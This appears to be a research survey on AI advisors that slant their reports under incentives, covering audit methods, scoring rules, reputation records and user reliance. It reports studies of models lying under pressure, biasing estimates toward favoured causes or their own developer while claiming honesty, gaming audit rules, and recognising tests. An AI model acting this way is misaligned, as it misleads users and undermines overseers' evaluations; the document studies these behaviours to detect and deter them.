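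Suppose half of a clinic's clinicians are skilled and half are less skilled. When choosing between two equally likely diagnoses, the skilled ones are right 90% of the time and the less skilled ones 60%. An AI is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. Patients would do best if the skilled clinicians trusted their own judgment and the others followed the AI. But then only skilled clinicians would ever override the AI, so any override, even a wrong one, would prove that a clinician was skilled. The less skilled clinicians would therefore start overriding it too, to appear skilled.

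In equilibrium, the less skilled clinicians override the AI in about 78% of their disagreements with it, although they are right in only 39% of those disagreements. This lowers their accuracy to about 62%, from the 70% they would achieve by following the AI. They would behave this way even if they knew exactly how good the AI is. Weitzner also finds that a less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse. Overriding it is less likely to be a mistake, and skilled workers disagree with it more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill.

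The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, and another in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The judges may simply have been mistaken.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested what clients think when an AI visibly corrects an expert. Their 157 participants planned a university timetable with a human adviser, who in some versions missed an invalid course choice. Depending on the version, the adviser caught the error unaided, the adviser asked an AI to check, or the AI stepped in automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

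Advisers who had made an error lost trust, and participants were less willing to use them again, even though the error did no harm. The AI gained no extra trust for catching the error, so an AI can do valuable work without building a reputation among the people who benefit. Involving an AI made no significant difference to trust in the adviser, which suggests that clients minded the visible mistake more than the use of a machine. An expert who expects to be corrected would still have a reason to keep the AI out of the client's sight.

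Managers and clients can therefore change how often professionals accept advice without changing what those professionals think of it. An assessor who finds that clinicians often override an AI should ask who sees the overrides, and whether anyone would think less of a clinician who always agreed.

### What to expect from a particular group of users

Users will probably trust a new AI product from the start. In the terms of the Confidence Game, it may begin with a robust reputation that a single failure would not destroy. Whether users then become more discerning depends mainly on the task. A programmer can see within seconds that suggested code crashes, while someone who asks about a diet or a career may never learn whether the advice was good. For diet or career advice, the advisor's penalty for a miss, D, is therefore close to zero, however careful the user is.

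Expertise may be less protection against being misled than it seems. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who said they knew more about a subject answered more questions correctly but were no harder to mislead. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring that trait. Very few participants called their knowledge advanced, so these results are weak evidence about professionals.

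Evidence about long-term use is scarce. Five conversations in one session can't show how reliance changes over hundreds of consultations. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study of repeated legal decisions in which trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and when its errors occurred. It also describes research that followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved depended on how they chose to use the AI's feedback. If users' own judgement weakens as they rely on an advisor, they will also become worse at noticing its errors, but studies of trust rarely measure this.

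Differences between users also affect the advisor's incentives. About 36% of the ten-round sequences that Biswas and colleagues could classify were best described by an estimate that never moved. In the earlier example, D is 4, false alarms carry no penalty, and the advisor warns of any risk above 10%. If a third of users account for the whole effect of a miss, D is 12 for them and zero for everyone else. An advisor that could tell its users apart, as the therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to do, would warn that third of any risk above about 3% and never warn the others.

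## Testing whether reports bend to incentives

An auditor can look for this kind of selective reporting by changing what the advisor gains from being followed while keeping the cases the same. A full audit has five steps:

1. Collect the advisor's reports on the same cases with and without a stake in being followed.
2. Compare the two sets of reports for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.
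3. Vary the stakes, the number of consultations still to come and the advisor's stated reputation.
4. Find out what was correct in a random sample of cases where users rejected the advice.
5. Measure whether users follow good advice more often than bad.

### The same cases with and without a stake

An advisor that calls a dangerous drug combination safe may be slanting its report or may not know about the danger. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lies from errors by asking a model about the same fact neutrally and under pressure to deceive. The neutral answer counts as the model's belief only if the model answers related questions consistently. The model is dishonest if it makes a statement that contradicts this belief, and inaccurate if the belief itself is false.

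A more accurate model is not always more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared many models' statements with their beliefs. Qwen-2.5-7B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B on honesty (60% to 56%) but lower on accuracy (50% to 64%), so a test of accuracy alone would have ranked the less honest model first. The triage study of ChatGPT Health did not compare statements with beliefs.

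For an advisor, the stake might be a fee for each recommendation that the user accepts, as in the Confidence Game. But a prompt about fees changes more than the incentive. When Arghal and colleagues put mathematics questions inside the game, their model got more of them wrong. An auditor should therefore add a control prompt of the same length in which the advisor earns the same fee whether or not the user follows the advice. The controls in *Resist and Update* (2026) showed that Qwen2.5-7B wasn't reacting to just any change in wording. The model changed its answer 77% of the time under pressure to do so, but never in response to matched changes in style and prestige.

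Another option is to reverse the incentive. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and one below it would send the donation to a bad cause, or the reverse. The number of spots is the same either way, so a consistent difference between the estimates is a bias, and most models showed one. In one example, where an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million while repeatedly calling it honest. Auditors therefore can't rely on a model's account of how it reached an answer.

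The same method works on more ordinary questions. Claude models put a lower probability on the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so this is not a fair ranking. An auditor could similarly ask a medical advisor about two equivalent products, one from its own vendor and one from a rival.

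Some differences will be noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the plain version twice shows how large the noise is. To study cases where the advisor has low confidence, the auditor should use one plain run to select the cases and the other as the baseline, to avoid mistaking noise for an effect of the stake.

### Calibration, discrimination and sample size

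Suppose an advisor gives two equally large groups of answers, one right 50% of the time and the other 80%. When it has no stake, it reports those figures as its confidence. If a stake leads it to add 10 points to every report, users who notice can subtract them. If it instead reports 75% for every answer, its average overconfidence is also 10 points, but users can no longer tell the two groups apart from its reports. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy would give the same result in both cases.

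A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In this example, the honest reports and the reports with 10 points added both score 66%. Reporting 75% for everything scores 50%.

The auditor also needs enough cases. In the Confidence Game experiment, answers with at least 90% confidence were right 86.8% of the time in the plain version and 74.0% in the game. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of finding one by chance when none exists, the auditor needs

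(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.868 × 0.132 + 0.740 × 0.260) / (0.868 – 0.740)² ≈ 147

high-confidence reports in each condition, or about 150. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Only about 70% of the model's reports were that confident, so the auditor would need to ask about 220 questions. A gap half as large would take about 520 high-confidence reports per condition.

The 150 questions should all be different. If the auditor instead asked 75 questions twice, and the correlation between the two results was 0.5, the 150 reports would give only about as much information as 100 independent ones. Arghal and colleagues used some questions more than once and allowed for this when calculating their margins of error.

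### A benchmark for biased advisors

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turns Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk into a test for language models. The language model sees a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for a risk between 0 and 100%, and sends one short message to a listener who wants to act on the true number. The prompt tells the language model that it does best if the listener acts on a somewhat higher number. This bias is 0, 1, 4, 8 or 12 percentage points. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the larger the bias, the fewer bands of risk a credible report can distinguish.

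The team first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received 200 numbers at each level of bias under three prompts: one neutral, one telling it to maximise its own payoff and one stressing honesty. This produced 12,000 messages. The team then added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and further experiments, bringing the total to 39,569 messages. The listener was a statistical program, not a person or language model, and it learned to estimate the true number from the messages.

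The table shows how much information the messages carried under the three main prompts, on a scale from 0 (they revealed nothing) to 1 (they revealed the number). It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

| Advisor's bias | Most bands possible in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact reports | 1.00 | 1.00 |
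| 1 point | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 4 points | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 8 points | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 12 points | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' reports revealed far more about the true number than the theory allows. The models mostly just added their bias to it, so an advisor with a 12-point bias would report a 30% risk as 42%. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed payoffs or honesty.

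Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that this exaggeration gains the advisor nothing, because the listener learns to subtract it. This only holds if the listener can learn the size of the bias. A user who took "42%" at face value would do what the advisor wanted. So although the models preserved the information in their reports, a high score on this benchmark doesn't mean the reports are safe to believe without correction.

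In a further experiment, each model's prompt included the number of bands the theory allows. The reasoning models then named a correct band in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. But naming bands usually left the advisor worse off, because the statistical listener could no longer work out the exact number. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models would choose to be vague when vagueness would benefit them.

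When the prompt instead asked for an impossible number of bands, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a correct one in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. This suggests that Gemini was working out the bands, while the others may have been reproducing a familiar formula.

The team also checked whether the models understood the game by asking which action would be best for the listener and which for the advisor. The reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 checks (91%) and the others in 39 of 60 (65%). The overall pass rate was 76%, well below the team's target of 95%. Llama accounts for much of the shortfall, but without it the rate would still be about 88%. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the main result, since the models that understood the game best also added their bias to the true number.

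A parsing error nearly led the team to a false conclusion. Its original program read only the first number in each message, so it took "Interval 7" to mean 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 to mean 0.51. This made GPT-5.5 seem to convey very little in a condition where 80% of its messages named the bands exactly. A similar error was possible in the Confidence Game experiment, where 16.6% of the model's answers in the game gave an option's value or some other text instead of just its letter, compared with 0.5% when it was asked plainly. A program that looked only for letters would have marked those answers wrong and exaggerated the effect of the incentive. Auditors should read a sample of the raw reports from every condition before trusting any score.

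### Stakes, horizon and reputation

Reports can bend to a stake whether or not the advisor is managing its reputation. An advisor that manages its reputation should be more honest when it has many consultations ahead of it, and should slant its reports more in important cases or when its reputation is secure enough to survive an error. The auditor can test for this by changing these conditions one at a time. The auditor might tell the advisor in one prompt that the user will return twenty times, and in another that this is the last consultation. A second pair of prompts might differ only in whether the user followed nine of the last ten recommendations or two. The auditor should repeat each comparison in several wordings, since gpt-oss-120b's response to the same game changed with the wording.

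If an advisor's reports don't change when the stated incentives do, the advisor may be honest, or it may be ignoring the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models either answer a question or abstain to avoid a penalty for being wrong. As the penalty rose, they kept answering, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. A model this insensitive to stated penalties could pass the auditor's test even if it had learned in training to slant its reports on important subjects.

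The auditor therefore also needs to check important cases separately. Suppose an advisor states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which concern serious dangers. It is right in 828 of the 900 routine cases and 72 of the 100 serious ones. Its average calibration is perfect, since it is right 900 times in total, but it is wrong in 28% of the serious cases. A random sample of 150 recommendations would include only about 15 serious ones, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

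Serious cases may also be harder, so the auditor should compare reports with and without a stake in both serious and less serious cases. Suppose high-confidence reports are right 87% of the time in three of these four groups, but 74% of the time in serious cases with a stake. Showing that the stake has a larger effect in serious cases would take about 260 high-confidence reports in each group.

### Cases where users rejected the advice

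Suppose users accept 700 of an advisor's 1,000 recommendations, and 630 of these (90%) turn out to be right. Nobody knows what would have happened in the other 300 cases, so the accepted cases alone can't show how accurate the advisor is overall. If 270 of the rejected recommendations were also right, the advisor is 90% accurate and its users reject good and bad advice at the same rate. If only 150 were right, the advisor is 78% accurate and its users are good at spotting its errors.

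The auditor could check a random 60 of the 300. If 30 were right, the best estimate would be that 150 of the 300 were right, and the advisor's overall accuracy would be 78%, give or take about 4 points. How to check depends on the work. A coding tool can attempt rejected tasks without anyone using the results, but a medical auditor may have to rely on follow-up calls or independent experts.

The sample has to be random because otherwise an advisor can influence which of its reports the auditor checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), using models that report how much each piece of information affected their answer. The auditor tests a report by changing a piece of information and seeing whether the answer changes. These tests are noisy, so even an honest report loses some points. If the auditor mostly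 checks the pieces that the model calls important, the model can avoid losing points by calling them unimportant.

In a simulation, a program that maximised its score under that rule reported 37% of the influences as zero. When the choice of checks didn't depend on the reports, it reported every influence truthfully. Choosing 10% of the checks independently of the reports brought truthful reporting to about 98%. Five commercial models responded similarly when the prompt listed each option's payoff, but adapted much less when it described only the checking rule. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the rule than of a habit in current models.

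The same weakness appears when following advice prevents anyone from seeing whether it was right. If an expert advises against funding a start-up and it goes unfunded, no one learns how it would have done with the money. Even if the auditor spends most of the budget on suspicious or important reports, every rejected case should have some chance of being audited.

### Whether users follow the right advice

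An advisor can report honestly and still have users who follow it at the wrong times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments that measured this. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which lets researchers see whether the advice changed that answer. A participant who had already made the same mistake as the AI has not shown reliance on its advice.

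Suppose clinicians at two clinics answer yes-or-no questions, see the advice and then give a final answer. At each clinic, the advice contradicts the clinician's first answer in 100 cases, and is right in 60 of them:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (of 60) | 45 | 30 |
| Switched to incorrect advice (of 40) | 5 | 20 |
| Total switches | 50 | 50 |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 50 |

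Clinicians at both clinics accept half of the advice they initially disagree with, so a vendor that measured only acceptance would see no difference. But at Clinic A, reliance depends on whether the advice is correct. Clinicians there switch to correct advice 75% of the time, which researchers call relative AI reliance, and resist incorrect advice 88% of the time, which they call relative self-reliance. At Clinic B both figures are 50%, so clinicians are equally likely to accept correct and incorrect advice.

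An auditor needs to measure both over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), because an advisor that everybody ignored would look best if only over-reliance were measured. Thirteen of the experiments in the review measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance.

Asking clinicians for an answer first may make them think harder than they usually would, so reliance could be worse in ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so the results are a poor guide to what professionals would do.

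Most of the experiments also used questions with a definite right answer, but a risk report can be right even if nothing happens. In the imaginary clinic, referring a patient with a 40% risk is appropriate even if the patient stays well. For such advice, the auditor should judge the user's decision by the best estimate of the risk available at the time, not by the outcome.

### When the model recognises the test

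A model may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 76% and 89% on the measure of discrimination described above. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

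The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, and another which found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

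One practical check is to count how often a model mentions being tested. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers compare this rate in their safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. But the developers warn that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

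A model that recognizes an audit could bias the results in either direction. It might report honestly because it is being checked, or bluff more freely because the fees are obviously imaginary. The Confidence Game's prompt openly described a game, so its bluffing rates could overstate or understate bluffing in real use.

To make a test more like real use, an auditor can replay real consultations and change only the line that sets the advisor's stake. The auditor should also replay some consultations unchanged and compare the new reports with the originals. If they differ by more than the advisor's answers normally vary, the advisor is probably treating the replays differently from real use, and the auditor shouldn't assume that the test results apply to real users.

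## Rewards, records and checks that keep an advisor honest

An audit can show that an advisor slants its reports, but the advisor will keep slanting them as long as it is rewarded for doing so. Developers can change what they reward, record-keepers can change what users learn about past reports, and users can limit how much any one report influences them. Each of these remedies can fail, and several can help a dishonest advisor if set up badly.

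### Scoring the advisor's probabilities

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what then happened. The rule is proper if an advisor can expect its best score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if it can expect a worse score from any other report. The quadratic score, for example, penalizes the advisor by the square of the difference between its reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

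Suppose an advisor believes that a risk is 30%. If it reports 30%, its expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 – 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 – 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

If it reports 10%, its expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 – 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 – 0.1)² = 0.243 + 0.007 = 0.25.

Understating the risk adds 0.04 to the advisor's expected penalty, the square of the 20-point gap between its belief and its report. Reporting 50% would add the same amount.

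Other scores that look just as sensible don't have this property. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the same advisor would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 30% and only 0.30 by reporting 0%, and it would do best to report 0% for every risk it believed was below 50%.

Even the quadratic score penalizes small lies only slightly. The clinician in the imaginary clinic refers patients at a risk of 25% or above, and an advisor who reports 25% when it believes the risk is 20% lowers its expected score by only 0.0025. If each referral were worth 0.01 to the advisor on the same scale, it would gain by reporting 25% for every patient whose risk was between 15% and 25%. A proper score therefore keeps an advisor honest only if the penalty for misreporting outweighs whatever the advisor gains by being followed.

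### When the report decides what gets scored

The guarantee also holds only if the scorer always learns the outcome and the report doesn't affect it. Much advice meets neither condition. Suppose the clinic can't tell whether a referred patient would have deteriorated without treatment, so it leaves those patients out of the score. For a patient with a 20% risk, an honest report leads to no referral and an expected penalty of 0.16. A report of 25% leads to a referral and no penalty, so the advisor would overstate the risk to avoid being scored.

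A small change in the scoring makes the advisor understate risk instead. Suppose the developer awards one point for each scored case, minus the quadratic penalty, and nothing for a case it can't score. If a patient's risk is 30%, an honest report leads to a referral and earns nothing, while a report of 24% avoids the referral and earns about 0.79 points on average. The extra point would not change the advisor's incentive if the developer learned every outcome.

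A developer can fix this by investigating a random sample of the hidden cases. If the developer investigates one in ten and counts each of them ten times, the advisor's expected score is the same as if the developer had investigated them all. Sampling works for coding tasks that users rejected, but not for referred patients, because nobody can learn what would have happened without treatment unless a doctor withholds it.

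Scoring the advisor on what happens after treatment doesn't work either. If referral cuts a patient's risk from 40% to 10%, the advisor's best report is 25%, the lowest figure that still gets the patient referred. That report has an expected penalty of 0.11, compared with 0.18 for an honest report of 40%.

A bonus may help when an expert advises against a start-up to avoid being judged. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest paying experts extra when a risky option they proposed succeeds, and adjusting the payment to get more or fewer such proposals. An institution can also limit its losses by approving only some of the proposals, but it then learns more slowly how good the expert is. A bonus for success suits advisors that are too cautious, but it would give the advisor in the Confidence Game, which already gains by being followed, another reason to bluff.

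### Training a model to state its doubts

Developers can use a proper score as a training reward. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, asked Llama-3-8B quiz questions and had it rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The reward was the logarithm of the confidence if the answer was right, and of one minus the confidence if it was wrong. This score is also strictly proper, and its penalty for near-certain wrong answers is severe: 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. At 100% the penalty would be infinite, so the team capped it.

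The team rewarded only the confidence rating and left the answers alone. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the discrimination, where 50% is chance:

| Questions | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, used in training | 35 points | 2 points | 59% | 86% |
| Medical exams, not used in training | 45 points | 11 points | 51% | 66% |
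| Common sense, not used in training | 28 points | 29 points | 54% | 64% |

Training improved the model's confidence reports but not its accuracy, which stayed at 63% on the general knowledge questions. Some of the improvement carried over to medicine, but calibration on the common-sense questions got no better, so a developer has to test calibration separately on each subject the advisor will cover. The team trained only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and two of these still had calibration errors of 13 and 15 points afterwards. The eleven-step scale is also too coarse for rare dangers, since risks of 1% and 4% would both round to 0.

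This training did not reward the model for being liked or followed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLHF reward models favour answers that state high confidence. If a developer trained one model for both approval and calibration, the two rewards would conflict, and the result would depend on their relative size. Hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before rating an answer, should reduce that conflict.

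### Penalising false labels

Outsiders who can't retrain an advisor can still check whether its labels are accurate. Redfin, an American property website, calls a home "hot" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) tracked 2,150 hot homes around Chicago and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

They then worked out what a platform would do if it were penalized for such gaps. In one example, a quarter of a platform's products are good, and customers buy a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The platform profits from every sale. Its penalty is proportional to the gap between what it claims about a group of products and the truth, multiplied by the size of the group.

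Without a penalty, the platform would recommend everything and customers would ignore it. If the penalty is high enough, the platform can recommend all the good products and a third of the bad ones, and truthfully say that half of its recommendations are good. Customers then buy every recommended product but gain nothing on average, because the bad purchases cancel out the good ones. The penalty makes the platform's claims true, but the platform still hides which products are good.

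The same thing could happen in the imaginary clinic, where the advisor can flag 15 safer patients along with the 20 endangered ones and still have them all referred. If it labelled all 35 "25% risk", it would receive no penalty for miscalibration. The quadratic score would add 1.05 penalty points per 100 patients, because the label is 15 percentage points too low for the endangered patients and 20 too high for the safer ones. Where outcomes are available, a developer should therefore prefer a proper score, which also rewards the advisor for distinguishing between higher and lower risks.

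When the penalty is lighter, customers have to ignore some recommendations to keep the platform from making too many. If the penalty in the example is half the size needed for full trust, they buy only half of the recommended products. Guo and Shmaya also find that a platform facing a light penalty may make more extreme claims, which are easier to detect when false. Airbnb, for instance, requires its "superhosts" to cancel fewer than 1% of bookings, so two recent cancellations would make guests suspicious.

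In this model, raising the penalty never lowers the platform's maximum profit and often increases it, because customers trust the platform more. A vendor may therefore welcome an audit of its calibration even if users gain little from the audit.

### What a public record should show

A public record of past reports gives an advisor something to lose, but a complete record makes some kinds of communication harder to sustain.

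Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, give the example of a construction firm that proposes one project after another to a series of mayors. A third of the projects are good for the city, and only the firm knows which. The firm gains 1 from every approval, while the mayor gains 1 from approving a good project and loses 1 from approving a bad one. Their average gains per project depend on what the firm recommends:

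| Firm's behaviour | Firm gains | Mayor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Its recommendations mean nothing, so mayors reject every project | 0 | 0 |
| It recommends only the good projects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It recommends the good projects and half of the bad ones | 2/3 | 0 |

Suppose each mayor can see every past recommendation and how it turned out. The firm will then tell the truth if it values the next project at least 75% as much as the current one, because a single lie would end its credibility. It can't do better by lying occasionally. For the firm to be willing to lie about some bad projects and admit that others are bad, the mayors would have to punish each lie by ignoring its advice for long enough to cancel the gain. The firm would still average no more than 1/3, and the mayors would miss good projects while ignoring the firm.

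A coarser record avoids these punishments. Suppose it shows only whether the firm is "in good standing", meaning that at least half of the projects it recommended over a long period turned out well. The firm can now recommend half of the bad projects and keep its standing. The mayors can't tell whether it has recommended its full share of bad projects yet, so each treats a recommendation as 50% likely to be right and follows it. Best and Quigley compare this to eBay, which sorts sellers into bands according to their feedback over a fixed period. The later journal article, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that coarse summaries can support, without such punishments, any pattern of communication that the sender prefers to a single round of cheap talk.

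In the most profitable case, the coarse record is better for the firm and worse for the mayors, who gain nothing instead of 1/3. But the firm also prefers telling the truth to being ignored, so a coarse record can support honesty too. How much the mayors gain depends heavily on the standard. If good standing required 90% of recommended projects to succeed, the firm could add only one bad project to every nine good ones. The firm would gain about 0.37 per project, and the mayors would gain about 0.30, nearly as much as they would if the firm were completely honest.

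Users should therefore ask who sets the standard. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) notes that Best and Quigley's result requires a third party that can commit to a system of records. A vendor that publishes its own accuracy figures could lower the standard or start a new period after a bad month. Pei also shows that a complete history doesn't guarantee honesty. A patient sender may still be able to profit from some lies if users don't know how much it dislikes lying.

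A single summary also hides which cases went wrong. A useful record would report serious cases separately and mark each change of model.

Users' own decisions can also distort the record. Antler and Bachi (2026), in *Naive calibration*, model someone who learns what a signal means from past cases but whose actions affect which cases enter the data. For example, a clinic that mostly records what happened to patients it sent home will learn little about the warnings it acted on.

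### Getting users to check the advice

Outcome feedback helps people learn which advisors to trust, but it comes too late for the decision at hand. An interface can instead prompt users to check doubtful advice before they act on it. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a pilot study of this approach with 180 people. Its design treats the AI's uncertainty as a strategic signal that affects whether users accept or verify its answers over repeated decisions. People verified more often and accepted far fewer wrong answers without checking.

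Checking every answer would use up much of the time that an AI saves. If a check takes two minutes and always finds the error, and an undetected error wastes ten minutes, checking saves time on average only when the chance of an error exceeds 20%. But an advisor that is 75% confident, and gains when users accept its answers, could avoid a check by claiming 81%. Prompting users to check based on the advisor's stated confidence therefore gives it a new reason to exaggerate. Users can reduce that incentive by also checking some of its most confident answers at random.

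#### Adjusting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried adapting an AI's advice to the user's trust in it. Doctors made diagnoses and other participants answered science questions, each working through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After every problem, they saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

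The team then had the AI give reasons for its advice when trust was low, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but did not help those who rejected good advice. The groups were small, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

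In ordinary use, few people would rate their trust after every answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour. A vendor that profits when users accept its advice could also abuse the approach by showing sceptical users the supporting reasons but never showing trusting users the doubts.

#### Staying silent

An advisor can also say nothing when its advice is unlikely to help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed advisors that take into account how likely the advice is to be right, how likely a particular expert is to accept it, and how much effort a disagreement will require from that expert. In simulations, these advisors added more value than conventional ones. But like the filter for vaccination reminders, they may withhold correct warnings that an expert habitually dismisses.

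Abstaining also affects how readily people accept the advice an AI does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some got advice from an AI every time, while others used one they knew would sometimes abstain. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when their AI sometimes abstained, while those who didn't tended to accept less. The self-described experts seem to have found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's opinion with their own. When they got constant advice, they accepted less of it over time, and abstention slowed that decline.

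The team chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so the experts' greater acceptance was not a response to better advice. Accepting more of the advice was good here because all of it was appropriate, but an advisor could use the same method to win acceptance for bad advice. Participants never learned whether the AI had been right, so they could not check whether its abstentions were justified.

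An advisor can also avoid being scored by staying silent. A developer could prevent this by treating silence as a report of the average risk. In the imaginary clinic, silence about a patient with a 40% risk would then count as a report of 12%, which adds about 0.08 to the expected quadratic penalty.

### Limiting the effect of extreme reports

Users can protect themselves without knowing how an advisor misreports. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, assume that an advisor tells the truth with a known probability and might otherwise say anything. The user then gets the best worst-case result by accepting moderate reports at face value and treating more extreme ones as if they were at the edge of a trusted range.

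In their medical example, a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and the doctor has evidence of their own that is as good as the AI's. Ordering a needless test is as bad as missing an illness. The trusted range then depends on how likely the AI is to be honest:

| Probability that the AI is honest | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
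| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI is 90% likely to be honest and reports a 98% chance of illness, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 20%. If the doctor took the report at face value, combining it with that evidence would give 92%. The doctor should instead treat the report as 76%, which gives a combined chance of 44%, and not order the test. Under this rule, the AI can never cause a test without some support from the doctor's own evidence. If missing an illness is worse than ordering a needless test, the trusted range moves up, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low ones less.

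The rule also caps honest reports. When an honest AI finds nearly conclusive evidence, the doctor loses some of that evidence's value in exchange for protection against a dishonest AI.

A user who has no evidence of their own and only two options should generally trust the advisor completely or not at all. In the imaginary clinic, an honest advisor flags 20 patients whose risk is 15 points above the clinician's threshold of 25%. The worst possible advisor would flag the other 80, whose risk is 20 points below it. Following the advisor is worthwhile only if

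probability honest × (20 × 15) > probability dishonest × (80 × 20),

which requires the clinician to be more than 84% sure that it is honest. Earlier, a clinician who was 80% sure was right to act on a warning, because they suspected nothing worse than exaggeration. A clinician who can't rule out anything should ignore the same warning. The method therefore depends on an estimate of the advisor's honesty, which users may have little basis for making.

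### Adding a second advisor

Competition between advisors can reward the truth when a knowledgeable judge has to pick one of them. But many people combine the advice they get instead of choosing one advisor. Someone might hear a professional's recommendation, ask ChatGPT about it, and settle between the two.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows that this can lead even a well-meaning advisor to misreport. Suppose a flood forecaster expects a river to peak at 4 metres and wants residents to believe that. Residents already expect 4 metres, but half of them will also consult a personal AI, which will predict 2 metres. The forecaster knows the AI's answer because anyone can ask it the same question. Residents give equal weight to their own expectation, the forecaster's report and, if they consult it, the AI's prediction.

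If the forecaster reports 4 metres, the residents who ask the AI will expect 3.3. The forecaster does best on average by reporting 4.6 metres, which leads those who ask the AI to expect 3.5 and those who don't to expect 4.3. The second group would have been exactly right if the forecaster had been honest, so the AI causes their error even though they never used it.

The problem disappears if the forecaster knows who has consulted the AI. It can report 4 metres to residents who haven't and 6 to those who have, and everyone ends up expecting 4. But the report of 6 is false, and if residents realised that the forecaster was compensating, they would start to discount its reports and it would have to exaggerate more. It would be better for the forecaster to see the AI's answer and explain why it disagrees.

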